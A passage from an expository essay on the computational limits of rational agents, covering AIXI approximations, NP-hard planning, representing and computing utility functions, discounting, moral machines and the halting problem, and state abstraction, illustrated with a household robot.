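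In 2011 Joel Veness and colleagues introduced MC-AIXI, a cruder approximation of AIXI that considers a much smaller family of environments and estimates the value of actions by simulating random futures. It learned to play tic-tac-toe, a simple form of poker and a version of Pac-Man in which it could see only part of the maze. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) gives guarantees for agents that combine approximate prediction with planning, but under explicit assumptions about both. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that brute-force versions of AIXI would need very rapidly growing amounts of computing power for steady gains in performance.

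AIXI shows that "maximise expected reward in any computable world" is a precise goal that no machine can fully achieve. It is much less informative about agents that face a limited range of environments. Leike and Hutter's proof uses an environment designed solely to penalise AIXI, and a household robot is unlikely to encounter one like it.

### What the theorems leave open

Bylander concluded from results like his that intractable theories cannot explain intelligence, because "no intelligent creature has the time to perform intractable computations". But he accepted that a method that quickly solves most cases, though not all, is valid when partial or approximate solutions will do. The theorems do not establish how often the hard cases occur.

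SAT is NP-complete, but engineers routinely use SAT programs to check circuit designs with hundreds of thousands of variables. Even random formulas are often easy. When each condition mentions three variables, the hardest formulas tend to have about 4.3 conditions per variable. With many fewer conditions, solutions are plentiful and a program soon finds one. With many more, the program runs into contradictions early and can rule out most possibilities without examining them.

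This does not mean that realistic problems are usually easy. People choose which problems to give SAT programs, and tend to keep using the programs where they work. Cryptographers create problems they hope are hard in nearly every case, so an agent that needs to break a code can't count on getting an easy one.

An agent may also settle for a good answer instead of the best one. If a delivery robot has to visit 50 offices and return to its starting point, finding the shortest route is NP-hard. But in 1976 Nicos Christofides found a polynomial-time method whose route is never more than 50% longer than the shortest, provided that going directly between two offices is never longer than going via a third. Some other problems are hard even to approximate, as Dagum and Luby showed for computing probabilities given evidence. So knowing that the exact version of a problem is NP-hard does not tell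 us how hard it is to approximate.

A problem's structure can let an agent avoid both difficulties. In the blocks world, a standard test for planning programs, a robot has to rearrange stacks of blocks on a table. Ten blocks have nearly 59 million arrangements, and finding the shortest plan is NP-hard. But the robot can move every out-of-place block to the table, along with anything stacked on top of it, and then build the stacks it wants from the bottom up. No block moves more than twice, so ten blocks never need more than 20 moves. Since any plan must move each of these blocks at least once, the robot's plan is at most twice as long as the shortest one.

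No such trick works for the 40 switches, because every plan must go through all trillion states. Both problems can be written in STRIPS notation, and a household robot might face either kind. Its problem is more like the blocks if it can put down whatever is in its way and deal with it later, and more like the switches if each task undoes the ones before it.

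## Can a realistic utility function be computed?

Planning programs start with goals or rewards that somebody has already written down. For the household robot, somebody would have to specify how good each of the 1.1 trillion combinations of its 40 facts would be. Writing down a utility function, evaluating it for one outcome, averaging it over many outcomes and finding its maximum are separate tasks, and for the same function one task can be easy and another very hard.

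### How many numbers does it take?

A complete table of the robot's utilities would have 2⁴⁰ entries. At one entry per second, the robot's owner would need about 35,000 years to fill it in. Bacchus and Grove (2013), in *Graphical models for preference and utility*, note that two of the entries can be chosen arbitrarily, because a utility function has no fixed zero point or unit, but this hardly reduces the work.

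If each fact contributes a fixed amount regardless of the others, the owner needs only 40 weights:

U(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₄₀x₄₀

Here xᵢ is 1 if fact i is true and 0 if it is false, and wᵢ is the fact's weight. If each pair of facts can also have a joint effect, there are 780 more terms, for a total of 820. Allowing for groups of three adds 9,880 more, and including groups of every size brings the total back to about 1.1 trillion.

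The owner can use a short form only if their preferences have the right structure. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's 1976 textbook, on which Bacchus and Grove draw, sets out the conditions. The additive form requires additive independence, meaning that preferences between lotteries depend only on each fact's probability, not on which facts tend to occur together.

Bacchus and Grove give an example that violates this condition. Someone's utilities for health and wealth are:

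| | Wealthy | Not wealthy |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 5 | 2 |
| Not healthy | 1 | 0 |

One lottery gives each of the four outcomes a probability of a quarter, so its expected utility is (5 + 2 + 1 + 0)/4 = 2. Another gives a 50% chance of being both healthy and wealthy and a 50% chance of being neither, so its expected utility is (5 + 0)/2 = 2.5. Both lotteries offer a 50% chance of health and a 50% chance of wealth, so any additive function would rank them equally. This person prefers the second lottery because wealth adds 3 to their utility when they are healthy and only 1 when they are not.

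These preferences still satisfy a weaker condition, utility independence. Rich or poor, the person prefers gambles with a higher chance of health, and the same goes for wealth. If every set of facts is utility independent of the rest, the utility function is either a sum or a product plus a constant. In this case it is a product:

U = (1 + 2h)(1 + w) − 1

where h is 1 for healthy and w is 1 for wealthy, and both are otherwise 0. A product for all the robot's facts would still need only about 40 numbers, although these numbers would then also fix how strongly any two facts interact.

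Utility independence also fails if a preference reverses. Suppose the robot's owner normally wants the blue cup on the table, but wants it on a high shelf when the grandson visits. The owner's utility function then needs a term that depends on both where the cup is and whether the grandson is visiting.

*Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (Braziunas and Boutilier, 2012) uses a form that allows for such cases. This form adds up the utilities of small groups of facts, and a fact can belong to several groups. The owner's preferences fit this form if the owner is indifferent between any two lotteries that give the same probabilities within each group. With 20 groups of five facts, the robot needs 20 × 2⁵ = 640 numbers.

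Small groups also make it easier to ask people what they want, because people have difficulty considering more than five or six attributes at a time. But when groups overlap, the owner's answers about one group are ambiguous, since the value of a shared fact could count towards either group. Braziunas and Boutilier therefore ask about each group while holding the facts in overlapping groups at standard values. They then put the groups on a common scale by asking two questions per group about complete outcomes, which makes 40 for the robot.

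The robot may not need all the answers before it acts. Suppose that two utility functions are consistent with what the owner has said. The first gives plan A a utility of 6 and plan B a utility of 10; the second gives A 7 and B 1. Choosing A could leave the owner at most 4 units of utility worse off than choosing B, while choosing B could leave the owner 6 units worse off than choosing A. The robot should therefore choose A under minimax regret, the rule Braziunas and Boutilier use.

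Most ways of assigning utilities to a trillion states have no short description. An agent without enough memory for the full table could not store such a utility function, so any utility function it uses must have a short description. A designer still has to find out whether a short function fits what people want. The independence conditions help because the designer can test them by asking people to choose between lotteries.

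### A button that somebody must press one day

A program can always evaluate a utility function over 40 facts if the designer can write it down, but this is not guaranteed when utility depends on an endless future. Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, gives the example of someone who has to press a button. Pressing it on any day has a utility of 10, and never pressing it has a utility of −10.

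We can write a history of the button as an endless string of digits, with a 1 on each day someone presses it and a 0 on every other day. A program computes the utility function if, given any history and any margin of error, it eventually stops and gives an answer within that margin of the true utility. Suppose the margin is 1 and nobody ever presses the button. The program has to stop, say after reading 1,000 zeros, and answer with a number within 1 of −10. It then gives the same answer for a history in which someone first presses the button on day 1,001, where the right answer is 10. There is a history like this whatever day the program stops on, so no program can compute this utility function.

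The argument applies to any utility function that can jump because of events arbitrarily far in the future. A program reads only finitely many days before it stops, so later days must make almost no difference to the utility. Every computable function of infinite histories has this property, which mathematicians call continuity.

The button example is artificial, but someone who wants a species never to die out has the same kind of preference, because the species could still die out however long it has survived.

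Discontinuous utility functions can also leave an agent without a best policy. Suppose pressing the button on day n has a utility of 10 − 1/n, but waiting forever has a utility of −10. Each day is then better than the one before, so even an agent with unlimited computing power could not choose the best day, because there isn't one.

### Preferences about events

Demski concludes that agents should not need a utility function over complete histories. He argues against a view he calls reductive utility, according to which:

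- the things an agent has beliefs about are complete physical descriptions of the universe;
- the agent's preferences are a function from these descriptions to numbers;
- that function is computable.

Under this view, an agent that cares about beauty needs a utility function that can identify beauty from a list of particle positions. Demski prefers to start with whatever the agent can think about, whether tables or quarks.

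He draws on the work of the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker, who assigned probabilities and utilities directly to events. An event is anything that could be true, such as "I press the button tomorrow". The agent may always be able to describe an event in more detail, so there need not be any complete descriptions of the world. But its utilities have to fit together. If events A and B cannot both happen, then

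U(A or B) = [P(A)U(A) + P(B)U(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

In ordinary expected utility theory, this equation follows from the utilities of complete outcomes. Jeffrey and Bolker require it without assuming that complete outcomes exist.

Suppose an agent's utility is 10 if it ever presses a button and −10 if it never does. It thinks there is a probability of 1/2 that it will never press the button, 1/4 that it will press it on day 1, 1/8 on day 2, and so on, so its expected utility is 0. If day 1 passes without a press, the probability that it will ever press the button falls to 1/3, and its expected utility falls to about −3.3. After ten days without a press, the probability is 1/1,025 and the expected utility is about −9.98. The agent can calculate these numbers even though no program can compute the utility function. It can also calculate that pressing the button now has a utility of 10, so it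 should press it.

This shows that an agent can sometimes reason about an uncomputable utility function, but not that it always can. Suppose somebody chooses a program at random by tossing coins, and a machine presses the button on day n if the program stops after exactly n steps. A computer can simulate this for any number of days. But the probability that the machine ever presses the button is the probability that a random program stops. No program can calculate that probability to every desired accuracy, so the expected utility is uncomputable too.

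Demski does not claim to have solved such problems, and he notes that expectations can still be extremely hard to calculate when the agent's probabilities are complicated. He would rather rely on logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. It requires only that an opponent could not too easily exploit the agent's expectations through bets. But he concedes that if waiting has some benefit, such an agent might expect every day to press the button later and never press it.

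A review published with Demski's post questions whether anyone needs uncomputable utility functions. The reviewer agrees that it is a mistake to define preferences over particles, but thinks a utility function can avoid this. That seems right for a household robot. If the house will stand for only 30 more years, a program can check each of the roughly 11,000 days to see whether someone pressed the button. Demski's argument matters more for preferences about an endless future, and some people seem to have such preferences.

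### Discounting and its price

The usual way to avoid the problem is discounting, which lets a program ignore the distant future, as with POMDPs. Suppose pressing the button on day n has a utility of 10 × 0.95ⁿ and never pressing it has a utility of 0. If nobody has pressed it after 135 days, a later press would add less than 0.01, so a program can stop and answer 0. The same method works for any utility function that sums discounted rewards with an upper limit on each reward.

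However, discounting changes the agent's preferences. The original owner did not care when someone pressed the button, but with a discount factor of 0.95 per day, a press on day 1 is worth about a thousand times as much as a press on day 136. If the same factor applies per year, preventing one death today is worth more than preventing 1,000 deaths in 135 years. In 1928, the economist Frank Ramsey called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible".

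A discount factor closer to 1 reduces this distortion, but the program then has to read further into the future. At 0.9999 per day, it has to read about 69,000 days before the remaining days carry less than a thousandth of the total weight.

Discounting is easier to defend when it represents risk. If there is a 5% chance each year that the house burns down and ends all later rewards, a reward in ten years should count for 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of the same reward today. The owner may care just as much about later rewards but be less sure of receiving them. This argument justifies only a discount factor that matches the actual risk, not one that a designer chose to shorten the calculation.

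### Easy to evaluate, hard to average or maximise

Even if a program can evaluate any single outcome in a billionth of a second, the agent still has to average over the outcomes an action might lead to and find the best outcome it can bring about. Either task can be hard when the other is easy.

For example, a robot has to put 40 household products into two cupboards. Some pairs, such as bleach and bread, should be kept apart, and the utility of an arrangement is the number of these pairs that the robot separates. This utility function has at most 820 terms, each involving no more than two facts, but finding the best arrangement is NP-hard. If the robot instead tosses a coin for each product, it separates each pair with probability 1/2, so the expected utility is half the number of these pairs.

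Expected utility can also be hard to compute when a satisfactory arrangement is easy to find. Suppose the owner is satisfied (utility 1) only if every condition on a list holds, and each condition has the form "this fact or that one", such as "the hall light is on or the cat is outside". If the cat is inside, the light must be on, which may settle another condition. A program can follow these consequences to quickly find an arrangement that satisfies the owner, if there is one. But if each of the 40 facts is independently equally likely to be true or false, the expected utility is the number of satisfactory arrangements divided by 2⁴⁰. Leslie Valiant proved in 1979 that counting these arrangements is in general as hard as counting the solutions of any logical formula, a problem known as model counting.

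| Utility function | Average over random facts | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of 40 weighted facts | easy | easy |
| Number of unsuitable pairs separated | easy | NP-hard |
| 1 if every either-or condition holds | as hard as model counting | easy |
| 1 if an arbitrary formula is true | as hard as model counting | NP-hard |

The difficulty comes from the utility function, not from working out probabilities, because the facts in these averages are as simple as coin tosses. A fast computer could check every combination of 40 facts in about 20 minutes, but it would need about 40 trillion years for 100 facts.

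Splitting the utility function into groups makes averaging easier, because the expected utility is the sum of the groups' expected utilities and the agent only needs the probabilities of the combinations within each group. Bacchus and Grove expect the largest savings when the groups match the structure of the network that supplies the probabilities. Splitting helps less with maximising, since the best choice for one group may rule out the best choice for another. But an approximate answer may be easy to find. In the cupboard problem, tossing coins on average separates half the unsuitable pairs and yields at least half the maximum utility.

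### The consumer problem

Economists usually describe a consumer as buying the affordable bundle of goods with the highest utility. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2021), in *The complexity of the consumer problem*, show how hard it can be to find that bundle when goods come in whole units. In their simplest case, each product has certain features, such as making calls, sending e-mail or playing music. A bundle has a utility of 1 if it covers every feature the consumer wants, and 0 otherwise.

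It is easy to check whether a given bundle covers everything within the consumer's budget, but deciding whether such a bundle exists is NP-complete. This is because the problem is the same as set cover, the problem of deciding whether a limited number of smaller sets can cover a larger one. The result also holds for utility functions with the properties economists usually assume, such as never falling when the consumer gets more of a good.

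The difficulty of finding the best bundle depends on how the utility function is written. If the consumer had a table of every affordable bundle and its utility, they could read down it and pick the best. But the table would be exponentially longer than the list of products. Gilboa and colleagues think people are more likely to work out a bundle's utility from what its products do.

They illustrate the problem with John, who spends slightly over $3 every morning on a coffee and a newspaper. He dislikes public transport but believes he can't afford $99 a month for a car. His friend Mary points out that he could buy the car if he gave up his coffee and newspaper, and he does so. John already knew all the prices, and Mary only drew his attention to a bundle he had not considered. If he had been maximising his utility, her remark would not have changed his choice.

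Gilboa and colleagues use this to explain why households copy each other. A better way to spend your money is hard to find but easy to recognise when you see it. They also think it explains why people set separate budgets for food, housing and entertainment, which replaces one very large problem with several small ones.

One objection is that a consumer has only one utility function, which may be easy to maximise even if others are not. Gilboa and colleagues reply that new products keep arriving, and each one gives the consumer a new function to maximise.

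*Complexity and economics* (2011) proves that if a consumer's behaviour fits the maximisation of any utility function, it also fits one that is easy to maximise for every budget. An economist who observes consistent choices therefore cannot conclude that the consumer has solved a hard problem. This is a good defence of economic theory as a description of behaviour, but only for consistent consumers. It does not cover John, who chose the coffee before Mary's remark and the car after it, with the same prices and income. The result is also little use to a robot's designer, who has to maximise the owner's utility function and cannot replace it with an easier one.

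### Moral utility functions

Consequentialists hold that the right action is the one with the best consequences, so a machine that followed their theory would need a utility function for everything that matters morally. Suppose an infallible adviser could tell the household robot how good the outcome of any plan would be. The robot has ten actions and uses each at most once. The number of plans it has to ask about depends on what counts as a plan:

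| Plans allowed | Number of plans |
|---|---|
| One action | 10 |
| One or two actions, in either order | 55 |
| One or two actions, where order matters | 100 |
| Any set of actions | 1,023 |
| Any set of actions, where order matters | 9,864,100 |

The order of actions often matters morally. Warning someone about a wet floor helps only if the robot does it before they walk across. If the adviser took a second to answer each question, going through every plan in the last row would take 114 days. With 20 actions, it would take about 210 billion years.

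Passamonti (2024), in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, notes that Stenseke has used this kind of combinatorial growth to argue that moral problems are intractable. If a plan's value can be any number, the growth is unavoidable, because the robot has to ask about every plan in case the one it leaves out is the best. But nobody could write down a moral theory that gave each plan a value unrelated to the others. If a plan's value is the sum of the values of its actions, the robot needs only ten answers, and should perform every action with a positive value.

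Actual moral theories probably lie between these extremes. The value of telling someone the truth may depend on whether they are safe, but not on the position of every cup in the house. This makes a moral theory short enough to write down, but a short function can still be hard to maximise, as the consumer problem shows.

Many consequentialists would accept this, because they treat their theory as a standard for judging actions rather than a method for choosing them. They expect people to follow rules and habits that usually lead to good results. The complexity results make it harder to blame an agent for failing to choose the best action when no agent could have found it in time, but they do not refute this version of consequentialism.

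### Does the halting problem rule out moral machines?

Passamonti makes a stronger claim, that machines that learn general moral principles from data and apply them to new situations cannot be moral agents. Such a machine has to decide whether an action has some moral property, such as being permissible, and whether the action is consistent with the machine's earlier moral commitments. Passamonti infers from Turing's proof about the halting problem (whether a given program will ever stop) that nobody can guarantee that the machine will always reach a decision. He argues that an agent without this guarantee cannot be a moral agent, and gives the example of a military drone that might never decide between its options.

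The inference does not follow from Turing's theorem. The theorem rules out a single method for deciding whether a program halts that works for every program and every input, and Passamonti himself states it in terms of an arbitrary machine. A designer can still choose a program that always halts. For example, the designer could use a programming language in which every loop has a limit fixed in advance, or add a timer that makes the drone hold its fire if it has not reached a decision within ten seconds. The timer works even if the designer could not predict which principles the drone would learn.

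Checking for consistency need not go on forever either. If the household robot's commitments concern only its 40 facts, a program can test whether they are consistent by trying all 1.1 trillion combinations. But consistency is undecidable in richer languages, such as the standard logic of "all" and "some".

Passamonti could reply that a drone has not really answered the moral question if it stops because its time has run out. This is a better argument, since a program that always halts can still give the wrong answer. For some moral questions, no program can give the right answer in every case. Suppose a door will stay locked until a program finishes, and it is wrong to start the program if it will never finish. A machine that judged every such case correctly could solve the halting problem.

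But a machine could refuse to start any program that it cannot prove will finish. It would sometimes refuse harmless programs, but it would never lock anyone in forever. People also have to act without settling every moral question, and they sometimes fail to reach a decision. If moral agents had to be guaranteed to reach a decision, or a correct one, people would not be moral agents either.

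## Can an agent leave out what does not matter without losing much?

The household robot has 1.1 trillion states because its model treats every combination of 40 facts as a separate state. If the living-room lamp never affects anything the owner cares about, the robot can ignore the lamp and halve the number of states. Computer scientists call this state abstraction, which means treating states as one when they differ only in ways that don't matter. It resembles Savage's choice of a small world, but researchers have proved limits on how much utility an agent can lose through state abstraction.

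### Merging states that behave alike

An abstraction is exact if the agent loses nothing by using it. Bisimulation is the strictest condition that guarantees this. *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Dean and Givan, 1997) uses it to shrink MDPs by grouping states into blocks. Two states can share a block only if every action gives the same reward in both and has the same probability of leading from each to any given block. A planner can then treat each block as a single state, and the best policy for the smaller problem is also the best for the original.

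Suppose the robot needs either the blue cup or the green cup to be clean, and it can "take a clean cup" or "wash a dirty cup". It can't ignore whether the blue cup is clean, because the green one may be dirty. But it can treat having only the blue cup clean and having only the green cup clean as the same situation, so it needs three blocks instead of four states.

Dean and Givan's algorithm starts by grouping states with the same rewards. If an action is more likely to lead to some group from one state than from another state in the same group, the algorithm splits the group containing those two states. It continues until no group needs splitting, which produces the fewest possible groups. The algorithm can work directly on a factored model, without listing every state.

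### Tracing dependencies back from the reward

In a factored model, there is also a simpler way to find facts that the robot can ignore. Suppose the robot gets a reward only for serving tea. A program starts with that fact and looks up which other facts help determine it, then which facts determine those, and so on:

- Whether the robot has served tea depends on whether the cup is on the table and whether the water is hot.
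- Whether the cup is on the table depends on whether it was in the cupboard and whether the cupboard was open.
- Whether the water is hot depends on whether the kettle is full and whether the power is on.
- Whether the kettle is full depends on whether the water supply is on.

If these facts depend on nothing else, only eight of the robot's 40 facts matter, and 256 states are enough. Each stands for 4.3 billion of the original states. A sweep of value iteration now takes 5,120 multiplications instead of 2.2 × 10¹³, which cuts the time from six hours to a few millionths of a second. The tracing is also quick, because the program looks up each fact only once. In the 1990s, Richard Dearden and Boutilier wrote programs that find the relevant facts in this way from the rules for actions.

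This method works backwards from the reward, so it leaves out the lamp. Dennett's robot R1D1 worked forwards from its action and got stuck working out side effects. But tracing backwards helps only if it eventually stops turning up new facts. If the robot starts from one fact and every fact depends on three new ones, three rounds of tracing add 3, 9 and 27 facts, and the robot has to keep all 40. The method also keeps a fact however weak its influence, so a cat that occasionally trips the robot could bring in every door, person and bowl of food that affects where the cat goes.

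### What does the agent need to preserve?

Bisimulation preserves the effects of all actions, even those that no sensible agent would choose. An agent that only wants to act well can merge more states. Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, describe five types of abstraction that they had set out in 2006. Each type in the table requires merged states to agree on less than the one above:

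| What merged states must agree on | Does planning with them give the best policy? |
|---|---|
| The reward and next block for every action | Yes |
| The value of every action under every policy | Yes |
| The value of every action if the agent acts optimally afterwards | Yes |
| The best action and its value | Yes |
| The best action | Not always |

Their example is a grid where each state consists of a position, a colour and a counter. The agent can raise the counter, which always costs 1, or change the colour, which costs more for some colours than for others. Neither is ever the best action. The agent can ignore the counter under the third condition because the counter doesn't affect the value of any action. It can ignore the colour only under the fourth, because the colour affects the value of changing the colour. With 100 colours and 100 counter values, ignoring both reduces the number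 of states by a factor of 10,000.

To see why the last condition is not enough, suppose a robot at a junction can enter a room on the left or one on the right. In both rooms the best action is to pick up the object, but the object on the left is worth 10 and the one on the right is worth 2. If the robot merges the rooms because they have the same best action, both directions appear to be worth 6, so it has no reason to go left.

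### Merging states that are only similar

Exact abstraction may not help at all if no two states are exactly alike. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, generated random MDPs with 100 states and found that the third condition didn't let them merge any. They therefore relaxed it. The Q-value of an action in a state is the expected utility of taking that action and acting optimally afterwards. They let states merge if, for every action, the Q-values differ by at most ε. They proved that the resulting policy loses at most

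2ε / (1 − γ)²

compared with the best policy, where γ is the discount factor.

In the proof, merging states changes each Q-value by at most ε, but this error also affects the values of earlier states, so the total error can reach ε/(1 − γ). The agent may overestimate a bad action and underestimate the best one by this much, so it can lose 2ε/(1 − γ) on a single choice. It may make such a mistake at every step, and adding up the discounted losses means dividing by 1 − γ again, which gives a total loss of at most 2ε/(1 − γ)².

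If ε is 0.01 and each reward is between 0 and 1, the guarantee is as follows:

| Discount factor γ | Largest possible utility | Largest possible loss according to the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 2 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 8 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 200 |

When γ is 0.99, the guarantee is useless, because no agent can lose more than 100 anyway. It is useful only if ε is below (1 − γ)/2, which is 0.05 when γ is 0.9 and 0.005 when γ is 0.99. So the further ahead an agent plans, the more alike two states must be for it to merge them safely.

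The formula describes the worst case, and abstraction often does much better. Abel and colleagues tested it with a discount factor of 0.95. For a grid of 40 squares with five mines, they set ε to 0.5. The formula then allows a loss of 400, although no agent could earn more than 20, but the agent still did almost as well as with the full grid. When an agent had to drive a taxi and deliver passengers, it lost nothing until ε reached about 0.025, but merging more states then reduced its performance sharply. Once an abstraction hides something essential, such as whether the passenger is in the taxi, the agent can't finish the job and earns nothing.

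The researchers used each problem's solution to decide which states to merge, so these experiments do not show that merging would have saved the agent any work. They also proved a much weaker guarantee for merging states with similar rewards and transition probabilities, which an agent can compare without solving the problem. For the smaller robot with 1,024 states and a discount factor of 0.9, this guarantee puts no useful limit on the loss unless ε is below about five millionths.

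An agent can get a better guarantee if it knows why a fact matters little. Suppose the robot's owner prefers the lamp off, which is worth at most 0.01 per step, and the lamp affects nothing else. A robot that ignores the lamp then loses at most 0.01/(1 − γ), which is 1 out of a possible 100 if γ is 0.99. The loss stays small because ignoring the lamp never leads the robot into a worse situation later. Dearden and Boutilier proved similar limits on this loss for planners that drop facts with little effect on the reward.

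Whether an agent can safely leave out an event depends on the event's consequences as well as its probability. Poole points out that a planner that considers only the most likely effects of driving will never plan to wear a seat belt, because it assumes that there will be no accident. Suppose an accident has a probability of 1 in 10,000, a seat belt reduces the harm from 1,000,000 to 100,000, and the inconvenience of wearing it is equivalent to a harm of 1. The belt reduces the expected harm by 90, so the driver should wear it even though an accident is unlikely.

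### Shorter lists of actions

An agent can also ignore some of its actions. The psychologist James Gibson used the word "affordances" for the actions that an object or place makes possible. A robot standing at the sink can wash a cup but can't open the front door, so it needn't consider that action. If only three of its ten actions are worth considering at each step, the number of 20-step plans falls from 10²⁰ to about 3.5 billion. A computer could compare them in a few seconds instead of 3,170 years.

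Another way to shorten the list is to combine actions into routines, which researchers call options. Thomas Dietterich explains in *State Abstraction in MAXQ Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* that a programmer defines each routine and its policy, and the agent learns to choose between routines as if they were single actions. If the robot has ten routines of five steps each, it can fill 20 steps in only 10,000 ways.

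Routines also let an agent ignore different facts at different times. While the robot is going to the kitchen, it needs to know where it is and which doors are open, but not which cups are clean. Dietterich found experimentally that ignoring such facts was important for his method to work well. But the robot can only find the best plan made up of its routines. If no routine includes collecting a dirty cup on the way to the kitchen, it will make two trips even when one would have been enough.

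Sometimes an agent can ignore most of its actions without knowing anything about them. If it picks 60 actions at random, there is a 95% chance that at least one of them is among the best 5%, whether it has a thousand actions or a trillion. This works well when good actions are common, but it doesn't help an agent that has to guess a password, because nearly all of the best 5% of guesses are as useless as the rest. The chance of missing a good action at least once also grows with the number of steps. If the agent samples 60 actions at each of 20 steps, the chance that every sample includes one of the best 5% is only about 39%.

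Sampling can also replace the long sums over possible next states. In 1999, Michael Kearns, Yishay Mansour and Andrew Ng proved that an agent with a simulator can choose nearly optimal actions in time that does not depend on the number of states. For each action, the agent simulates a few possible next states, then does the same from each of those. But the work grows exponentially with the number of steps the agent looks ahead. With ten actions and five samples of each, looking five steps ahead takes about 300 million simulations, and 20 steps takes about 10³⁴.

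### How hard is it to check that a fact is irrelevant?

Before dropping a fact, an agent may want to know that this is safe. Simas (2026), in *Less Is Harder Than More*, studies the problem for a system that makes a single choice after reading its inputs. In one example, a vehicle's controller has eight yes/no sensors. Six never affect which action is best. The other two detect hazards, and their four combinations are equally likely:

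| First hazard sensor | Second hazard sensor | Best action | Utility of best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | brake | 4 |
| 0 | 1 | steer | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | continue | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | continue | 4 |

With both hazard sensors, the controller's expected utility is 3.5. Without the second sensor, it should brake whenever the first reads 0. It then gets nothing when it should have steered, and its expected utility falls to 3. Without either sensor, it should always continue, which has an expected utility of 2.

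It is easy to prove that the second sensor matters, because two readings that differ only in that sensor have different best actions. Proving that a sensor doesn't matter means showing that no such pair exists. Simas proves that this problem is complete for coNP, the class of problems for which a program can check a proof of a "no" answer in polynomial time. With 40 yes/no facts, there are about 550 billion pairs of states to compare, which takes nine minutes at a billion pairs per second. With 100 facts, it would take 20 trillion years.

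Testing only a sample of cases is much faster but can be misleading. Simas also examined a program that recognises handwritten digits from the brightness of 16 blocks of an image. Eleven blocks were enough to reproduce all the program's answers on 510 different test images, but 15 were needed for all 4.3 billion possible inputs. Many of those inputs don't look like handwriting, so 15 may be more than the program needs in practice. But an agent that tests its abstraction only on familiar situations could drop facts that matter in unfamiliar ones.

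The program was a decision tree that divided all 4.3 billion inputs into 121 regions and gave one answer for each. All the inputs could therefore be checked by comparing regions with different answers, without trying each input. In general, the check can be fast if somebody supplies the right structure, but finding that structure takes additional work.

For agents that act repeatedly, checking is harder still. *The complexity of model aggregation* (2000) examines how hard it is to check a proposed grouping of the states in a factored MDP. Checking that states in the same group behave alike, even approximately, is complete for coNP^PP, a class that contains NP and lies within PSPACE. Checking may require adding up probabilities over exponentially many next states for every pair of states in a group. The paper concludes that without further assumptions this is "not likely to be a practical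 approach". The blocks that Dean and Givan's algorithm looks for may therefore be very hard to find even when there are few of them.

Even-Dar and Mansour (2003), in *Approximate Equivalence of Markov Decision Processes*, showed that finding the smallest MDP approximately equivalent to a given one is NP-hard, even when every state is listed. They also showed that a program can quickly check whether two listed MDPs are exactly equivalent.

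### Structure does not guarantee an easy problem

We might expect planning to be easy if facts influence each other in only one direction. For example, the robot may need the light on to find the cup, but moving the cup has no effect on the light. Researchers represent such relations with a causal graph, which has an arrow from fact A to fact B if some action that changes B also depends on A or changes A. The graph is acyclic if no path of arrows leads back to where it started. An agent can then change a fact without disturbing the facts that come before it in the graph.

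But Jonsson, Jonsson and Lööw (2013), in *Limitations of Acyclic Causal Graphs for Planning*, proved that planning is still PSPACE-complete when the causal graph is acyclic. They designed small groups of facts that any successful plan must change in a fixed order, which forces the plan to handle another fact first when it is false and then when it is true. By nesting this construction, they built problems whose plans must go through every combination of many facts, much like the row of 40 switches.

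Additional restrictions make these problems easier. If every change to a fact is either permanent or reversible under the same conditions, the problem is only NP-complete. If every fact has actions that can take it from any value to any other, a program can quickly decide whether a plan exists, but deciding whether a plan exists within a given length is still PSPACE-complete.

Planning with a hierarchy of abstractions has similar limits. The planner first makes a rough plan that covers only the most important facts, then fills in the details. Under ideal conditions, this greatly reduces the search. If a 20-step problem with ten possible actions at each step splits into four independent five-step problems, the planner has 400,000 sequences to compare instead of 10²⁰.

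However, Christer Bäckström and Peter Jonsson proved in 1995 that abstraction hierarchies can also make planning exponentially slower and lead to plans exponentially longer than necessary. This can happen with hierarchies that existing programs produce automatically.

Suppose a robot can open a door either by fetching and using a key or by pressing a button that works only when 40 switches are all on. If the rough plan leaves out the switches, pressing the button takes one action, while fetching and using the key takes two. The planner chooses the button, then fills in the details and produces a plan that takes about 35,000 years to carry out. It does not go back to consider the key, because the rough plan can be completed.

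Even so, Bäckström and Jonsson note in *All PSPACE-complete Planning Problems are Equal* (2011) that most of the problems researchers use to test planners are NP-complete or easier, and that many planners do well on them.

### What do people leave out?

People obviously ignore most facts when they plan, and psychologists have tried to find out how they choose which to keep. Mark Ho and colleagues, in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (2021), propose that people use the simplified version of a problem that has the highest value after subtracting the mental cost of using it:

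value of a simplification = utility of the plan it leads to − cost of keeping its details in mind

The utility is what the plan achieves in the real problem, not in the simplified one.

Suppose a maze has seven obstacles, and a person uses 1 unit of effort for each step they take and each obstacle they consider. Someone who considers all seven obstacles finds a route of 14 steps, for a total of 21 units. If considering only two obstacles leads to the same route, the total is 16. Someone who ignores every obstacle keeps walking into them and takes 25 steps, for a total of 25. The best choice is therefore to consider only the two obstacles that affect the route.

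In the experiments, people moved through mazes on a computer screen. The start, the goal and the obstacles changed each time, so participants had to plan a new route for each maze. Afterwards they rated, on an eight-point scale, how aware they had been of each obstacle. In a separate memory test, they saw two obstacles, said which one had been in the maze and rated their confidence. People tended to be more aware of the obstacles that the model predicted they would consider.

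People might simply remember the obstacles they passed, so the researchers also ran a version in which the obstacles disappeared before participants started moving. In another version, participants had to move the mouse over an obstacle to see it, which let the researchers record what they looked at while planning. The model also helped to predict the results of these experiments.

This is good evidence that people leave out details in a sensible way, at least in small mazes where they can see everything. But the model doesn't explain how they do it. Seven obstacles can be included or left out in 128 ways. Someone who applied the formula directly would have to plan a route for each version of the maze and work out what would happen if they followed it in the real one, which would take more work than solving the original maze once.

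In 2015, Thomas Icard and Noah Goodman took a similar approach to the causal frame problem, their name for the question of how people ignore irrelevant causes. To predict whether the grass will be wet tomorrow, you might consider the weather forecast but not whether a neighbour will wash the car. Icard and Goodman proposed that people reason with a small part of what they know about causes, balancing accuracy against the effort of thinking. This could explain why people often overlook alternative causes. As with the mazes, it is harder to explain how people find the right part.

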